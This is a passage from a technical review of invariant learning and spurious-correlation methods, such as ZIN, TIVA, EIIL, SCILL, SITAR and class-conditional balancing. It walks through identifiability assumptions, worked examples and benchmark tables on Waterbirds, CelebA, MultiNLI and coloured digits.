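*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves a parallel result for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. Each graph in its example joins a core subgraph to a spurious one, and the rates of agreement are the same as in the hospital example. Any learning algorithm must fail either in this world or in its mirror image.

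They also tested methods that infer environments. MoleOOD and GIL were designed for graphs, while EIIL was not. The table gives average performance in percent on four artificial datasets and eight that they describe as realistic.

| Method | Artificial graphs | Realistic graphs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| MoleOOD | 43.3 | 61.8 |
| GIL | 64.5 | 63.7 |
| EIIL | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| GALA | 79.2 | 73.6 |

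All three environment-inferring methods did worse than ERM on the realistic datasets, and two of them also did worse on the artificial ones. The third, GIL, did slightly better than ERM on the artificial graphs, probably because of its network architecture, since ERM with an interpretable architecture scored 64.6% there.

GALA, Chen and colleagues' own method, compares the examples that an ERM model gets right with those it gets wrong, and looks for the subgraph that the two sets share within each class. About three quarters of its lead over ERM on the realistic datasets comes from a graph version of the coloured digits, where GALA scores 68.9% and ERM scores 21.6%. On the other seven datasets, its average lead is 2.2 points.

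Chen and colleagues rule out the ambiguous case by assuming that the same part, either core or spurious, is more strongly associated with the label in every environment. They do not specify which part that is. They argue that this assumption resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues.

The assumption excludes the hospital example, where the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature at A and weaker at B, but it does not exclude the coloured digits. If shape is the core feature, colour is stronger in both environments, at 80% and 90% compared with 75% for shape. If colour is the core feature, it is still stronger in both, at 85% compared with 80% and 70% for shape. Both cases satisfy the assumption and have the same pooled data, so no algorithm that sees only the pooled inputs and labels can succeed in both.

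GALA's guarantee therefore needs further assumptions. Its theorem also requires a core subgraph of known size and an ERM model whose correct and incorrect predictions separate the variation in the spurious part. None of the four artificial datasets is the mirror image of another, so the experiments do not test the ambiguous case.

### Time, place and other auxiliary variables

A dataset without environment labels may still record when or where each example arose. Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, uses such an auxiliary variable A to divide the data into K environments. Its penalty is

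λ Σ_k [R_k(w, Φ) − R_k(w_k, Φ)],

where w is a classifier shared by all environments, w_k is a classifier fitted to environment k alone, and both use the representation Φ. The difference measures how much environment k would gain from having its own classifier. ZIN searches for the division ρ(A) that makes the penalty largest, while the model tries to keep both its loss and the penalty small.

Let H(Y | ·) be the lowest achievable logarithmic loss given some information. ZIN identifies the core features under two conditions:

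- **The core relation is stable.** H(Y | X_v, ρ(A)) = H(Y | X_v) for every division ρ. Once the core features are known, the auxiliary variable adds no information about the label.
- **Every spurious relation varies.** For each spurious feature, some division makes H(Y | X_s, ρ(A)) lower than H(Y | X_s) by at least a fixed positive amount.

If A is the hospital in World 1, both conditions hold. F₁ leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label whether or not the hospital is known. F₂ also leaves 0.722 bits in the pooled data, but only 0.675 bits on average when the hospital is known.

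The proof also requires a sufficiently flexible model, features that each add information about the label, and a penalty that does not vanish when the model adds another feature to a spurious one. Under similar assumptions, both conditions are necessary for ZIN. It discards some core features if the core relation is unstable, and it keeps a spurious feature if that feature's relation to the label never varies. This result covers only ZIN's objective, so another method with different assumptions could still succeed.

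A variable that directly causes the label, or that the label causes, usually violates the stability condition. So does any variable that identifies each combination of input and label. Such a variable can separate the examples where the core feature predicts the label correctly from those where it doesn't, which makes the core feature look unstable. Lin and colleagues point out that EIIL has this flaw because it assigns an independent weight to every example.

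In a simulation, the spurious feature matched the label in 99.9% of cases in the first half of a period and 70% in the second, while the core feature always matched it in 90%. With only each example's time as extra information, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment. IRM, which was given the true periods, reached 85.5%, while ERM reached 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. When the spurious feature still matched the label in 90% of cases in the second half, ZIN's accuracy dropped to 75.9% and IRM's to 76.5%.

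Examples with timestamps still need to be grouped into environments. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) shows that, under certain conditions, V-REx can have at least a 25% chance of failing to identify the core feature if each example is its own environment.

Lin and colleagues also classified satellite data by type of land cover, training outside Africa and testing in Africa. ERM was 58.3% accurate. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable and 62.5% with climate. They attribute the difference to climate carrying information about land cover itself.

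On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. ZIN's worst test accuracy was the same as ERM's, 47.6%, when it used one other facial annotation, and 67.3% when it used seven. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which probably depends on whether a person is smiling, so the stability condition may not hold exactly. The annotations also took work to collect, even though none recorded gender.

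### Environment information inside the input

In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) look for the auxiliary variable in the input. Their method, TIVA, searches for features that are independent of the label and uses them to divide the data into environments. For example, suppose scans come from two hospitals with the same proportion of sick patients, and each scan shows the hospital's name. The name is then independent of the label and separates the environments.

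The guarantee assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the causal structure rather than from effects that happen to cancel. A feature that is independent of the label then cannot be one of its effects. In any causal model of this type, once the label's direct causes are known, variables that are not its effects add no information about it. Tan and colleagues define the core features as the label's direct causes, so ZIN's stability condition holds. The guarantee also requires every spurious relation to vary with the features that TIVA finds.

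Faithfulness rules out the mirror world here. Suppose F₂ were the core feature in World 1. Among cases with F₂ = 1, the label is 1 for 90% of those at hospital A and 70% of those at hospital B, so the hospital would have to influence the label directly. But label 1 is equally common at both hospitals overall, so this influence would have to cancel exactly across the values of F₂, and faithfulness assumes that such exact cancellations do not occur.

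TIVA needs a feature that is independent of the label to divide the data, so it cannot work if the input consists only of F₁ and F₂, which are both associated with the label. When faithfulness fails, it can also divide the data by a harmful feature. Suppose the visible sign of disease is right for 80% of both sick and healthy patients, and a technician marks every scan on which it is misleading. The mark appears on 20% of scans in each class, so it is independent of the label. But the sign and the mark together determine the label exactly, because the sign is always right on unmarked scans and always wrong on marked ones. Dividing the scans by the mark therefore makes the sign look unstable.

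Anti-causal data, in which the label causes the core features, raise a further problem. A camera's sharpness may be unrelated to the type of bird in a photograph but still affect how reliably the bird's visible shape indicates its type. The relation between shape and label would then vary with sharpness, so the penalty would discourage the model from using shape.

TIVA's experimental results are mixed. On the land-cover task, both versions of TIVA reached about 68%, ahead of ZIN with location. On CelebA, the version that learns new features had a worst test accuracy of 60.3%, while the version that selects existing features reached 45.7%, slightly below ERM. In the hardest simulated setting, both versions fell below 35%, while ZIN reached 64.7% and EIIL 59.4%.

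### Assumptions about how networks learn

Most methods that infer groups from a trained model rely on a different kind of assumption, about which features a network learns and when.

**The network learns the shortcut sooner.** Learning from Failure depends on this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for it in a simplified network:

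β_s (2α − 1) > β_c.

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features in the input, and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. The theorem guarantees that the network learns the shortcut first only if the spurious feature is at least about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature at 95% agreement, or about 1.7 times as strong at 80%.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) varied the complexity of spurious features and the strength of their correlation with the label, and found that models do not always learn core and spurious features in separable phases. When the phases overlap, stopping training early would not produce a model that relies only on the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) limits its analysis to shortcuts that typically emerge early, and notes that many factors can produce shortcuts.

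Simplicity alone does not identify a shortcut, because a feature can be easy to learn and also be the right one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes cases in which a network relies on one feature over another that is equally or more predictive, so networks do have preferences that predictive value does not explain. But colour is the core feature when the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones, and a method that suppresses the easiest feature would remove it. EIIL's 17.8% on the mirrored digits shows how large the damage can be.

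**The shortcut holds for the majority, and the model's errors identify the minority.** This assumption holds if the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature. If it instead follows the core feature F₁ in World 1, its errors are the 20% of cases where F₁ is wrong. When a second model gives these cases half of the total weight, F₁ becomes uninformative, while F₂ still matches the label 80% of the time. The second model therefore learns the shortcut, F₂, which the procedure was meant to remove.

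Clustering has a similar limit. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) separates majority from minority examples by checking whether each example's representation is closer to the centre of its own class or of another class. The theorem supporting this method requires the spurious feature to be sufficiently strong. If the feature is weaker, some classes may not split.

According to Lin and colleagues, a method called heterogeneous risk minimisation assumes that the shortcut varies more between clusters than the features that define the class. This assumption would fail if the waterbirds in a dataset belonged to several very different species but all appeared against similar water, because the clusters would then follow the species and the background would look stable.

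### Identifiability results from 2025 and 2026

Most newer identifiability results still rely on environment labels. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) describes a condition under which the core variables of a linear model can be identified from finitely many labelled environments with unlimited data in each. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) requires that the relation between the selected variables and the label differ between environments whenever a core variable is left out or a spurious one is added.

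*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) uses simulations with two features to show that it can remain unclear which features are invariant even when environments are labeled. In one example, the first feature alone and the pair of features were both invariant across two environments, but only the first feature remained invariant when a third environment was added. In another example, only the pair remained invariant. Pooling the data leaves no variation between environments to learn from.

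### Protection without identification

The theorem rules out identifying the core feature from pooled data, but a model can be robust to changes in either feature without anyone identifying which is spurious. Suppose F₁ and F₂ each agree with the label 80% of the time, and a developer expects one of these rates to fall to 60% but doesn't know which. A model that follows F₁ will be right 60% of the time if F₁'s rate falls and 80% if F₂'s does. A model that gives the shared answer when the features agree and chooses at random when they disagree will be right 70% of the time in either case, because its accuracy is the average of the two rates.

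This protection can leave accuracy low when the possible changes are large. If one feature's agreement could fall to 10%, the same compromise would be right only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A developer could instead maximise the lowest accuracy across all groups defined by the label and either feature. In this example, no rule can raise that lowest accuracy above 50%, because full protection against both features requires discarding the information in both.

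Distributionally robust optimisation generalises this approach by minimising the highest risk over a set of distributions close to the training data. But if that set included every subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the data, even the core rule would have a worst-case accuracy of 0%, because the examples it misclassifies form such a subgroup.

A set that is too narrow leaves some changes uncovered. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that the performance of leading methods collapsed when the inputs within minority groups changed, and proposed a wider set that covers such changes. Its method still uses group labels to define the set. Without them, a developer has to restrict the subgroups another way, such as by listing background, colour and scanner brand as candidates. This requires some knowledge of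 the data, but not of which candidate will fail.

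## What can a conditional penalty do when the attribute is not recorded?

Pooled inputs and labels cannot in general identify a shortcut, so a penalty that works without a recorded attribute must rely on a further assumption. In the most direct example, Yi and colleagues designed one penalty that uses the attribute and a second that is an upper bound on the first, computed from losses alone. Both compare losses within each class, whereas the conditional penalties described earlier compare outputs or representations.

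### Conditional spurious variation

Let r(y, z) again be the mean loss in the group with label y and attribute value z. The conditional spurious variation (CSV) of a model f is

CSV(f) = Σ_y P(y) [max_z r(y, z) − min_z r(y, z)].

CSV(f) is the largest difference in mean loss between attribute values within a class, averaged over the classes. For every correlation shift from P to Q, the risk changes by at most CSV(f). Within a class, the risks before and after the shift are averages of the same group losses with different weights, so they can differ by at most the gap between the largest and smallest group loss.

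In the running example, with the error rate as the loss, the core rule is wrong 20% of the time in every group, so its CSV is 0. The shortcut is never wrong in two groups and always wrong in the other two, so its CSV is 1. If Z came to disagree with every label, the shortcut's error rate would rise from 10% to 100%, which is within the bound.

Every conditionally invariant model has a CSV of zero, but so do some models that are not conditionally invariant. Suppose a model gives every waterbird on land a 50% probability of being a waterbird. On water, it gives half of the waterbirds a probability of 100% and the other half 25%. The mean logarithmic loss is 0.69 in both groups, although the outputs depend on the background.

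### An upper bound without the attribute

Without the attribute, a developer can still compute the loss of every example but does not know which examples belong together. Suppose each attribute value accounts for at least a share c of its class. A group's mean loss is highest if the group consists of the examples with the highest losses. Because the group contains at least a share c of the class, its mean cannot exceed the average of the highest share c of losses. The same reasoning at the other end gives

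max_z r(y, z) − min_z r(y, z) ≤ (mean of the highest share c of losses) − (mean of the lowest share c of losses).

Distributionally robust optimisation uses similar reasoning about the worst possible subgroup. Here it applies within each class and at both ends of the range.

The bound can be exact when the attribute has three or more values, because one group can have the highest losses, another the lowest and the rest everything in between. With only two values, the two groups make up the whole class, so the bound is usually too high. Yi and colleagues use two attribute values in all four of their main datasets.

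The share c is usually unknown too. Yi and colleagues assume only that every group has at least one training example, so they set c to one divided by the number of training examples in the class. A share of that size is one example, so the bound becomes the largest loss in the class minus the smallest. The label-free penalty averages this difference over the classes.

Suppose a class has eight majority examples, each with a loss of 0.1, and two minority examples, each with a loss of 2.0. Now suppose one majority example is mislabeled and has a loss of 5.0.

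| Measure | Correct labels | One wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| True difference between group means | 1.9 | 1.29 |
| Highest fifth minus lowest fifth | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Largest loss minus smallest loss | 1.9 | 4.9 |

The wrong label raises the majority's mean loss to 0.71, so the true difference falls while the label-free measure more than doubles. The model can reduce that measure fastest by memorising the wrong label. Knowing that the minority makes up a fifth of the class would solve only part of this problem.

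### When the largest losses point to the minority

The label-free penalty works as intended only if the examples with the highest losses are mostly minority examples. That is plausible when the core feature explains nearly every label, because a model that follows the shortcut makes its worst errors where the shortcut fails. But if the core feature is noisy, some examples will have high losses under any rule.

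In the running example with logarithmic loss, the penalty averaged over the two classes equals half the difference between the highest and lowest log-odds that the model gives to label 1. It therefore restrains only the most confident predictions.

Without a penalty, the model is 97% confident when C and Z agree. When they disagree, it assigns 69% probability to the label that Z indicates. Increasing the penalty's weight λ first lowers the 97% and leaves the 69% unchanged. At λ = 0.21, both figures are 69%, so the model uses Z alone. At λ = 0.4, the output becomes the same for every input. The model does not follow C at any weight when the features disagree.

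If C matched every label instead, a model that used C alone could make all its losses small, so the ordinary loss and the penalty would both favour it. The label-free penalty depends on the assumption that C matches every label.

### The training algorithm

Both penalties contain a maximum, so training alternates between finding the largest differences in loss and reducing them. For each class k, let F_k list the difference in loss for every ordered pair. The pairs consist of attribute values if they are recorded and of individual examples if they are not. The training objective is

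average loss + λ Σ_k P(k) max_u u · F_k,

where u is a set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the largest difference. Because small changes in the model can move this weight abruptly from one pair to another, Yi and colleagues add an entropy term that spreads it out. Each training step then has five parts:

1. Draw a random batch and compute the ordinary loss.
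2. Draw a second batch for the penalty, with every group equally likely if the attribute is recorded and every class equally likely if it is not.
3. Compute the differences in loss and combine them with a running average from earlier steps.
4. Give each pair a weight proportional to exp(difference/ρ), where ρ controls how evenly the weights are spread.
5. Update the model to reduce the ordinary loss plus λ times the weighted differences.

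Yi and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches a point where small changes to the model no longer improve the smoothed objective, though not necessarily the best such point. After T steps, the smallest expected squared gradient is at most proportional to T^(−2/5), so reducing this bound tenfold takes about 316 times as many steps.

Their experiments don't meet the conditions of this theorem. In the theorem, the newest batch has a weight of T^(−2/5) in the running average, which is about 0.025 for T = 10,000 steps, but the experiments use 0.9. They also set ρ to 0.0001 on the four main datasets, which puts almost all the weight on the largest difference.

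### Results on the four main datasets

Yi and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments. Balanced sampling alone can improve worst-group accuracy, so they trained the ERM baselines on balanced batches too. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column gives the share of the gap that the label-free penalty closes, where the gap is the difference between class-balanced ERM and the penalty with attributes.

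| Dataset | ERM, balanced classes | Label-free penalty | ERM, balanced groups | Penalty with attributes | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.2 | 76.9 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 50% |
| Waterbirds | 68.8 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 63% |
| MultiNLI | 67.3 | 70.8 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 31% |
| CivilComments | 57.2 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 79% |

The label-free penalty also beat an older label-free method, which penalises variation among examples of the same class, by 2.9 to 10.3 points. But ERM with balanced groups beat the label-free penalty on every dataset. The penalty that uses attribute labels beat group DRO by 0.8 to 3.5 points. Yi and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, so the smallest of these differences may be noise.

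A model can have higher worst-group accuracy without depending less on the attribute. We can check whether it depends less by computing the CSV from the group accuracies, with the error rate as the loss. The next table gives the result in percentage points, with each class weighted by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | ERM, balanced classes | Label-free penalty | Penalty with attributes |
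|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 9.6 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| Waterbirds | 23.4 | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| MultiNLI | 10.7 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| CivilComments | 3.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

The label-free penalty clearly reduced this variation only on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised accuracy from 62.2% to 76.9% for blond men and from 91.0% to 96.1% for blond women. The accuracy gap between men and women shrank among blond people but grew from 6.2 to 9.5 points among dark-haired people. Dark hair is much more common, so the overall variation increased slightly.

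On CivilComments, the label-free model classified toxic comments more accurately and non-toxic ones less accurately, whether or not they mentioned an identity. This looks more like a greater tendency to label comments toxic than the removal of a shortcut. Even the penalty that used recorded attributes increased the variation on this dataset. The training penalty uses the logarithmic loss instead of the error rate, and the two need not move together, but the accuracy guarantee depends on the error rate.

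### How much balanced sampling contributes

In an ablation, Yi and colleagues replaced balanced sampling with uniform sampling. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | Label-free penalty | Penalty with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 41.8 | 60.0 | 91.0 |
| Waterbirds | 58.1 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.6 | 67.4 | 70.6 |
| CivilComments | 56.3 | 62.9 | 70.6 |

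On CelebA, the label-free penalty now does slightly worse than ERM with balanced classes (62.2%). On MultiNLI, it improves on plain ERM by less than a point. Without balanced sampling, the penalty with attributes does almost as well on CelebA but eight points worse on MultiNLI.

The label-free penalty did better in two simulations. In the first, Yi and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in which the attribute agreed with the label 99.5% of the time. On test data where this association was almost completely reversed, accuracy was 27.2% with ERM, 89.5% with the label-free penalty and 97.0% with the penalty that used attributes.

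The second simulation used handwritten digits with coloured foregrounds and backgrounds. In the hardest case, 99% of training images had colours tied to the digit. When the test images had random colours, the label-free penalty raised accuracy from 63.8% to 77.9%. When they had a new fixed colour for each digit, it raised accuracy from 52.8% to 62.3%, while the penalty that used the attributes reached 81.3%. These digits had no deliberately wrong labels, unlike the coloured digits in the earlier experiments, so neither simulation tests the case where the label-free penalty is most likely to fail.

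These results may also depend on group labels. Yi and colleagues list their settings but do not explain how they chose them or say whether the validation data had group labels. The label-free penalty has a weight of 1 on CelebA and 0.1 on the other three main datasets, and training lasts from 3 to 300 passes through the data. As with JTT, accuracy could be much lower if a developer chose these settings without group labels.

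### Balancing features between classes

A second approach leaves the loss unchanged and reweights the training examples. Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, try to make the spurious features have the same distribution in every class, so that they carry no information about the label. The reweighting method of Makar and colleagues has the same aim but needs the recorded attribute to calculate the weights. Zhao and colleagues replace the attribute with the features of a deliberately biased network, in three stages:

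1. Train a network on part of the data, typically half, with an extra term that pulls representations of the same class together. Both choices make the network's features depend more on the shortcut.
2. Within each class, find weights that bring the mean and covariance of these features as close as possible to those of the whole training set. The weights in each class add up to 1, which also balances the classes.
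3. Train a new classifier on examples drawn according to these weights.

If the biased network in the running example learned only Z, an example where Z disagrees with the label would receive nine times the weight of one where it agrees, the same ratio as with the recorded attribute. Z would then no longer predict the label, and the new classifier would learn C.

But if the first network learned C, the new classifier would learn Z, as can also happen with methods that reweight a first model's errors. If the first network learned both features, neither would carry any information about the label after perfect balancing. The method therefore assumes that the first network's features are almost entirely spurious. In their causal argument, Zhao and colleagues also assume that the core feature and the label correspond one to one, which excludes a noisy core feature such as C.

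The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent and, for class-conditional balancing, the spread over five runs. The ERM figures for the two image datasets match those in *Just Train Twice*.

| Dataset | ERM | Class-conditional balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 90.5 ± 0.3 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 85.3 ± 0.3 | 88.9 |
| CivilComments | 66.7 | 75.0 ± 0.3 | 73.7 |

These are strong results for a method that trains without group labels, although two other methods that Zhao and colleagues class as free of group labels did better on CelebA, at 86.5% and 88.5%. Class-conditional balancing had a larger advantage on tasks with ten classes. When only 0.5% of the coloured digits had a colour that conflicted with the label, it was 83.2% accurate, compared with 35.2% for ERM and 63.1% for group DRO.

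The learned weights followed the hidden groups fairly well. On Waterbirds and CelebA, minority examples received about ten times as much weight as majority examples. These weights don't completely remove the association between the label and the spurious attribute. For waterbirds to have the same mix of backgrounds as the whole training set, those on land would need 54 times the weight of those on water. Zhao and colleagues limit the ratio between weights to about 20 on Waterbirds because extreme weights make the optimisation unstable.

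They chose among trained models by average or worst-class validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. But on Waterbirds, even average accuracy favours a model that ignores the background, because the validation set is balanced. They also used test accuracy to compare different limits on the weights and different shares of data for the first network. The values they used on Waterbirds were among the best in these comparisons, so their choice may have drawn on some information about the groups. The results also depend heavily on the first stage, since leaving out the term that pulls each class together lowered accuracy by up to 16 points.

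### Penalising sensitivity to features that follow the label

A third approach assumes that shortcuts are more strongly correlated with the label than core features are. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) uses this assumption in a method called SITAR. SITAR first compresses each input into a list of numbers, called latent dimensions, from which a second network can reconstruct the input. An extra loss term encourages the dimensions to represent separate properties, such as colour and shape.

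During training, SITAR adds random noise to each dimension in proportion to that dimension's absolute correlation with the label. The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy version and also give similar outputs with and without the noise. It therefore becomes less sensitive to the dimensions that correlate most strongly with the label.

For small amounts of noise, Pal and colleagues show that this is equivalent to penalising the classifier's Jacobian, the matrix of its sensitivities to each dimension, together with its curvature. For a linear classifier with weights w_j, the curvature is zero and the term for similar outputs equals

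α² Σ_j v_j² w_j²,

where α sets the amount of noise.

In the running example, with features and labels coded as −1 and 1, C has a correlation of 0.6 with the label and Z has 0.8. The penalty is therefore proportional to 0.36 w_C² + 0.64 w_Z². Suppose a linear model minimises half the squared error plus λ times this sum. Without the penalty, C has a weight of 0.28 and Z has a weight of 0.67. Once λ exceeds about 1.5, C has the larger weight, so the model's prediction has the same sign as C when the two features differ. If both features received the same amount of noise, Z would keep the larger weight at every λ. This is consistent with Pal and colleagues' finding that equal noise did not help in an experiment on coloured digits.

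The method works here because the shortcut is the stronger feature. If the feature with a correlation of 0.8 were the core feature instead, the calculation would be the same, but the penalty would move the model toward the shortcut. This would happen with the coloured digits if colour were the core feature, a case Pal and colleagues do not test.

On a version of the standard coloured digits, SITAR was about equally accurate however strongly colour followed the label in training. When colour matched 90% of training labels and only 10% of test labels, SITAR's accuracy was 71.5% and ERM's was 27.3%. When colour matched every training label, SITAR still reached 70.3%, while ERM fell to 0%. In that case no training example has a colour that disagrees with its label, so only the assumption about correlations can separate colour from shape.

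SITAR also worked when colour matched only 70% of training labels, even though shape matched 75%. This is probably because shape is spread over several latent dimensions, each only weakly correlated with the label. If so, SITAR's success depends on how the encoder divides the features as well as on how predictive they are. When Pal and colleagues weakened the term that separates the dimensions, accuracy after the reversal fell to about 10%, the same as ERM in that comparison.

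They also trained on CelebA and Waterbirds with every minority example removed, and then on the standard training sets with a pretrained encoder. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Task | ERM | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority groups only | CelebA, blond hair | 27.5 ± 4.3 | 58.9 ± 2.5 |
| Majority groups only | CelebA, attractiveness, with smiling as the shortcut | 15.3 ± 1.3 | 61.0 ± 1.7 |
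| Majority groups only | Waterbirds | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 31.0 ± 1.8 |
| Standard, pretrained encoder | CelebA, blond hair | 47.2 | 81.1 |
| Standard, pretrained encoder | Waterbirds | 72.6 | 87.3 |

When the training data has no minority examples, SITAR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Pal and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to separate the bird from a complex background when the encoder learns from raw pixels. With the standard training data, SITAR matches JTT on CelebA and beats it by 0.6 points on Waterbirds.

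SITAR had a small advantage over ERM on medical images. Pal and colleagues trained it to detect tumour tissue on slides from three hospitals and tested it on slides from two others, where its accuracy was 83.3% ± 2.1, compared with 81.6% ± 0.6 for ERM. The hospitals' slides differ in staining and scanners, and a visible sign of disease could easily correlate more strongly with the label than either of these does. SITAR would then add more noise to the sign of disease than to the staining or scanner differences.

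## Does it help to infer the groups or environments first?

A developer who has neither environment labels nor a recorded attribute can use an algorithm to infer groups or environments from the training data. The developer then treats these as if they were annotations and trains the final model with an invariance penalty or group-robust training. The impossibility theorem for pooled data still applies, so the inference stage has to rely on some assumption about the shortcut.

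### How EIIL chooses its environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, look for the environments in which an existing model most violates invariance. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
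3. Freeze the environments and train a new model on them with IRM, group DRO or another method that needs environments.

With two classes, the best solution to step 2 is simple. Let y be the label, coded −1 or 1, and let s be the reference model's log-odds for label 1. With logarithmic loss, one example contributes

−ys / (1 + e^(ys))

to the derivative that IRMv1 penalises. This term is negative when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. EIIL sums these terms within each environment and divides by the size of the whole dataset, so the penalty is largest when one environment holds all the correct predictions and the other holds all the errors.

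In the running example, C matches the label in 80% of cases and Z in 90%. The table shows how often each feature matches the label in the two inferred environments.

| Reference model | Feature | Correct predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Z | C | 80% | 80% |
| Follows Z | Z | 100% | 0% |
| Follows C | C | 100% | 0% |
| Follows C | Z | 90% | 90% |

If the reference model uses only Z, then only C is stable across the environments, and IRM learns the core rule. IRM learns the shortcut if the reference model uses only C, because only Z is then stable. A reference model that uses both features well still predicts the label that Z indicates, so it produces the same environments as one that uses Z alone.

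Creager and colleagues tested this dependence by varying the share of wrong labels in the coloured digits. Colour matched the label in 85% of training images on average. With more than 20% wrong labels, ERM learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM trained with the true environments. With less than 10%, ERM learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when its reference model was programmed to use only colour.

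### EIIL's results

On the standard coloured digits, Creager and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 68.4% ± 2.7 for EIIL with inferred environments and 65.5% ± 2.3 for IRM with the original ones. Inferred environments can perform this well because they differ more in how often colour matches the label. Colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of images in the two original environments, but would match in 100% and 0% in environments inferred from a reference model that used only colour.

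For the next two datasets, they trained the final model with group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments | 61.6 ± 1.3 | 67.0 ± 2.4 | 69.8 ± 2.4 |

"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" tested its method, EIIL, on US census records altered so that sex and race predicted income in training and the association reversed in the test data. EIIL was 78.8% accurate on the test data, compared with 31.1% for ERM.

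On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better when the reference model was not fully trained. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks rely most on the background early in training. A fully trained network also makes almost no training errors, which gives EIIL little basis for separating examples into environments. Users therefore have to decide when to stop training the reference model, and Creager and colleagues suggest using worst-group validation accuracy where it is available. They used the same measure to choose every method's settings on CivilComments.

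Published figures for EIIL on Waterbirds vary widely. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* lists 87.3%, almost nine points above the original result. Small differences in such tables are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Two criteria for inferred groups

Chen and colleagues developed the two conditions described earlier to judge inferred groups. One, falsity exposure, requires every spurious association to vary across groups. This includes associations with combinations of spurious features, so a function of those features that has the same predictive relation to the label in every group violates the condition. The other, label balance, requires equal class proportions.

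A split into majority and minority examples may not satisfy falsity exposure when there are two shortcuts. Suppose the running example again contains the second shortcut V, which matches the label in 85% of cases. A reference model that uses Z and V predicts according to Z whenever they disagree, so its errors are exactly the cases where Z is wrong. V matches the label in 85% of cases in both groups, so the final model drops Z but keeps V.

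The inferred groups can also differ in label balance. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL's inference to two-class MultiNLI data, one group had 2.87 examples of class 0 for every example of class 1, and the other had 0.17. Even a core feature that is right for 80% of examples in each class would then violate predictive invariance, because when it indicates class 0, it would be right 92% of the time in one group and 40% in the other.

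Maximising the violation of invariance does not prevent this. Creager and colleagues describe a faster version of step 2 that sorts examples by the reference model's output and separates the labels at each output level. Putting the two classes in separate environments also maximises their measure of violation, and no feature can satisfy predictive invariance across these environments.

### Strata instead of errors

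Chen and colleagues' fix, SCILL, groups examples by what the reference model predicts instead of by whether it is right. Starting with the whole training set, it uses a t-test to compare the model's log-odds between the two classes. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, it splits the set at the median prediction and repeats the test on each half. Within each final group, called a stratum, the prediction carries almost no further information about the label.

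If the reference model uses Z and V, the running example has four strata, one for each combination of the two attributes. Label 1 makes up 98%, 61%, 39% and 2% of the examples in these strata. SCILL gives each example the weight P(y)/P(y | stratum), which makes the class proportions match across strata. In the weighted data, neither Z nor V predicts the label, but C still matches it 80% of the time in every stratum.

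These are the weights of Makar and colleagues, with the stratum in place of the recorded attribute. Like EIIL, SCILL depends on the reference model. If that model followed C, the weights would remove C. Chen and colleagues prove that the final model satisfies conditional invariance if the reference model uses only spurious features and predicts as well as those features allow.

### Which penalty works best on inferred groups?

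Chen and colleagues combined both kinds of groups with IRM, V-REx, conditional MMD and PGI, a penalty that compares the groups' average predictions within each class.

One dataset consists of digits with two shortcuts, a colour and a small patch, and a quarter of its labels are wrong. In the other test, models are trained on MultiNLI and evaluated on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words no longer indicate that one sentence follows from the other. Each cell gives two test accuracies in percent, the first with settings chosen on ordinary validation data and the second with settings chosen on data like the test set.

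| Penalty | Digits, EIIL | Digits, SCILL | HANS, EIIL | HANS, SCILL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 50.6 / 63.6 | 62.5 / 67.5 | 65.4 / 66.4 | 69.1 / 68.7 |
| V-REx | 51.2 / 64.0 | 62.1 / 67.6 | 65.2 / 66.9 | 69.7 / 71.2 |
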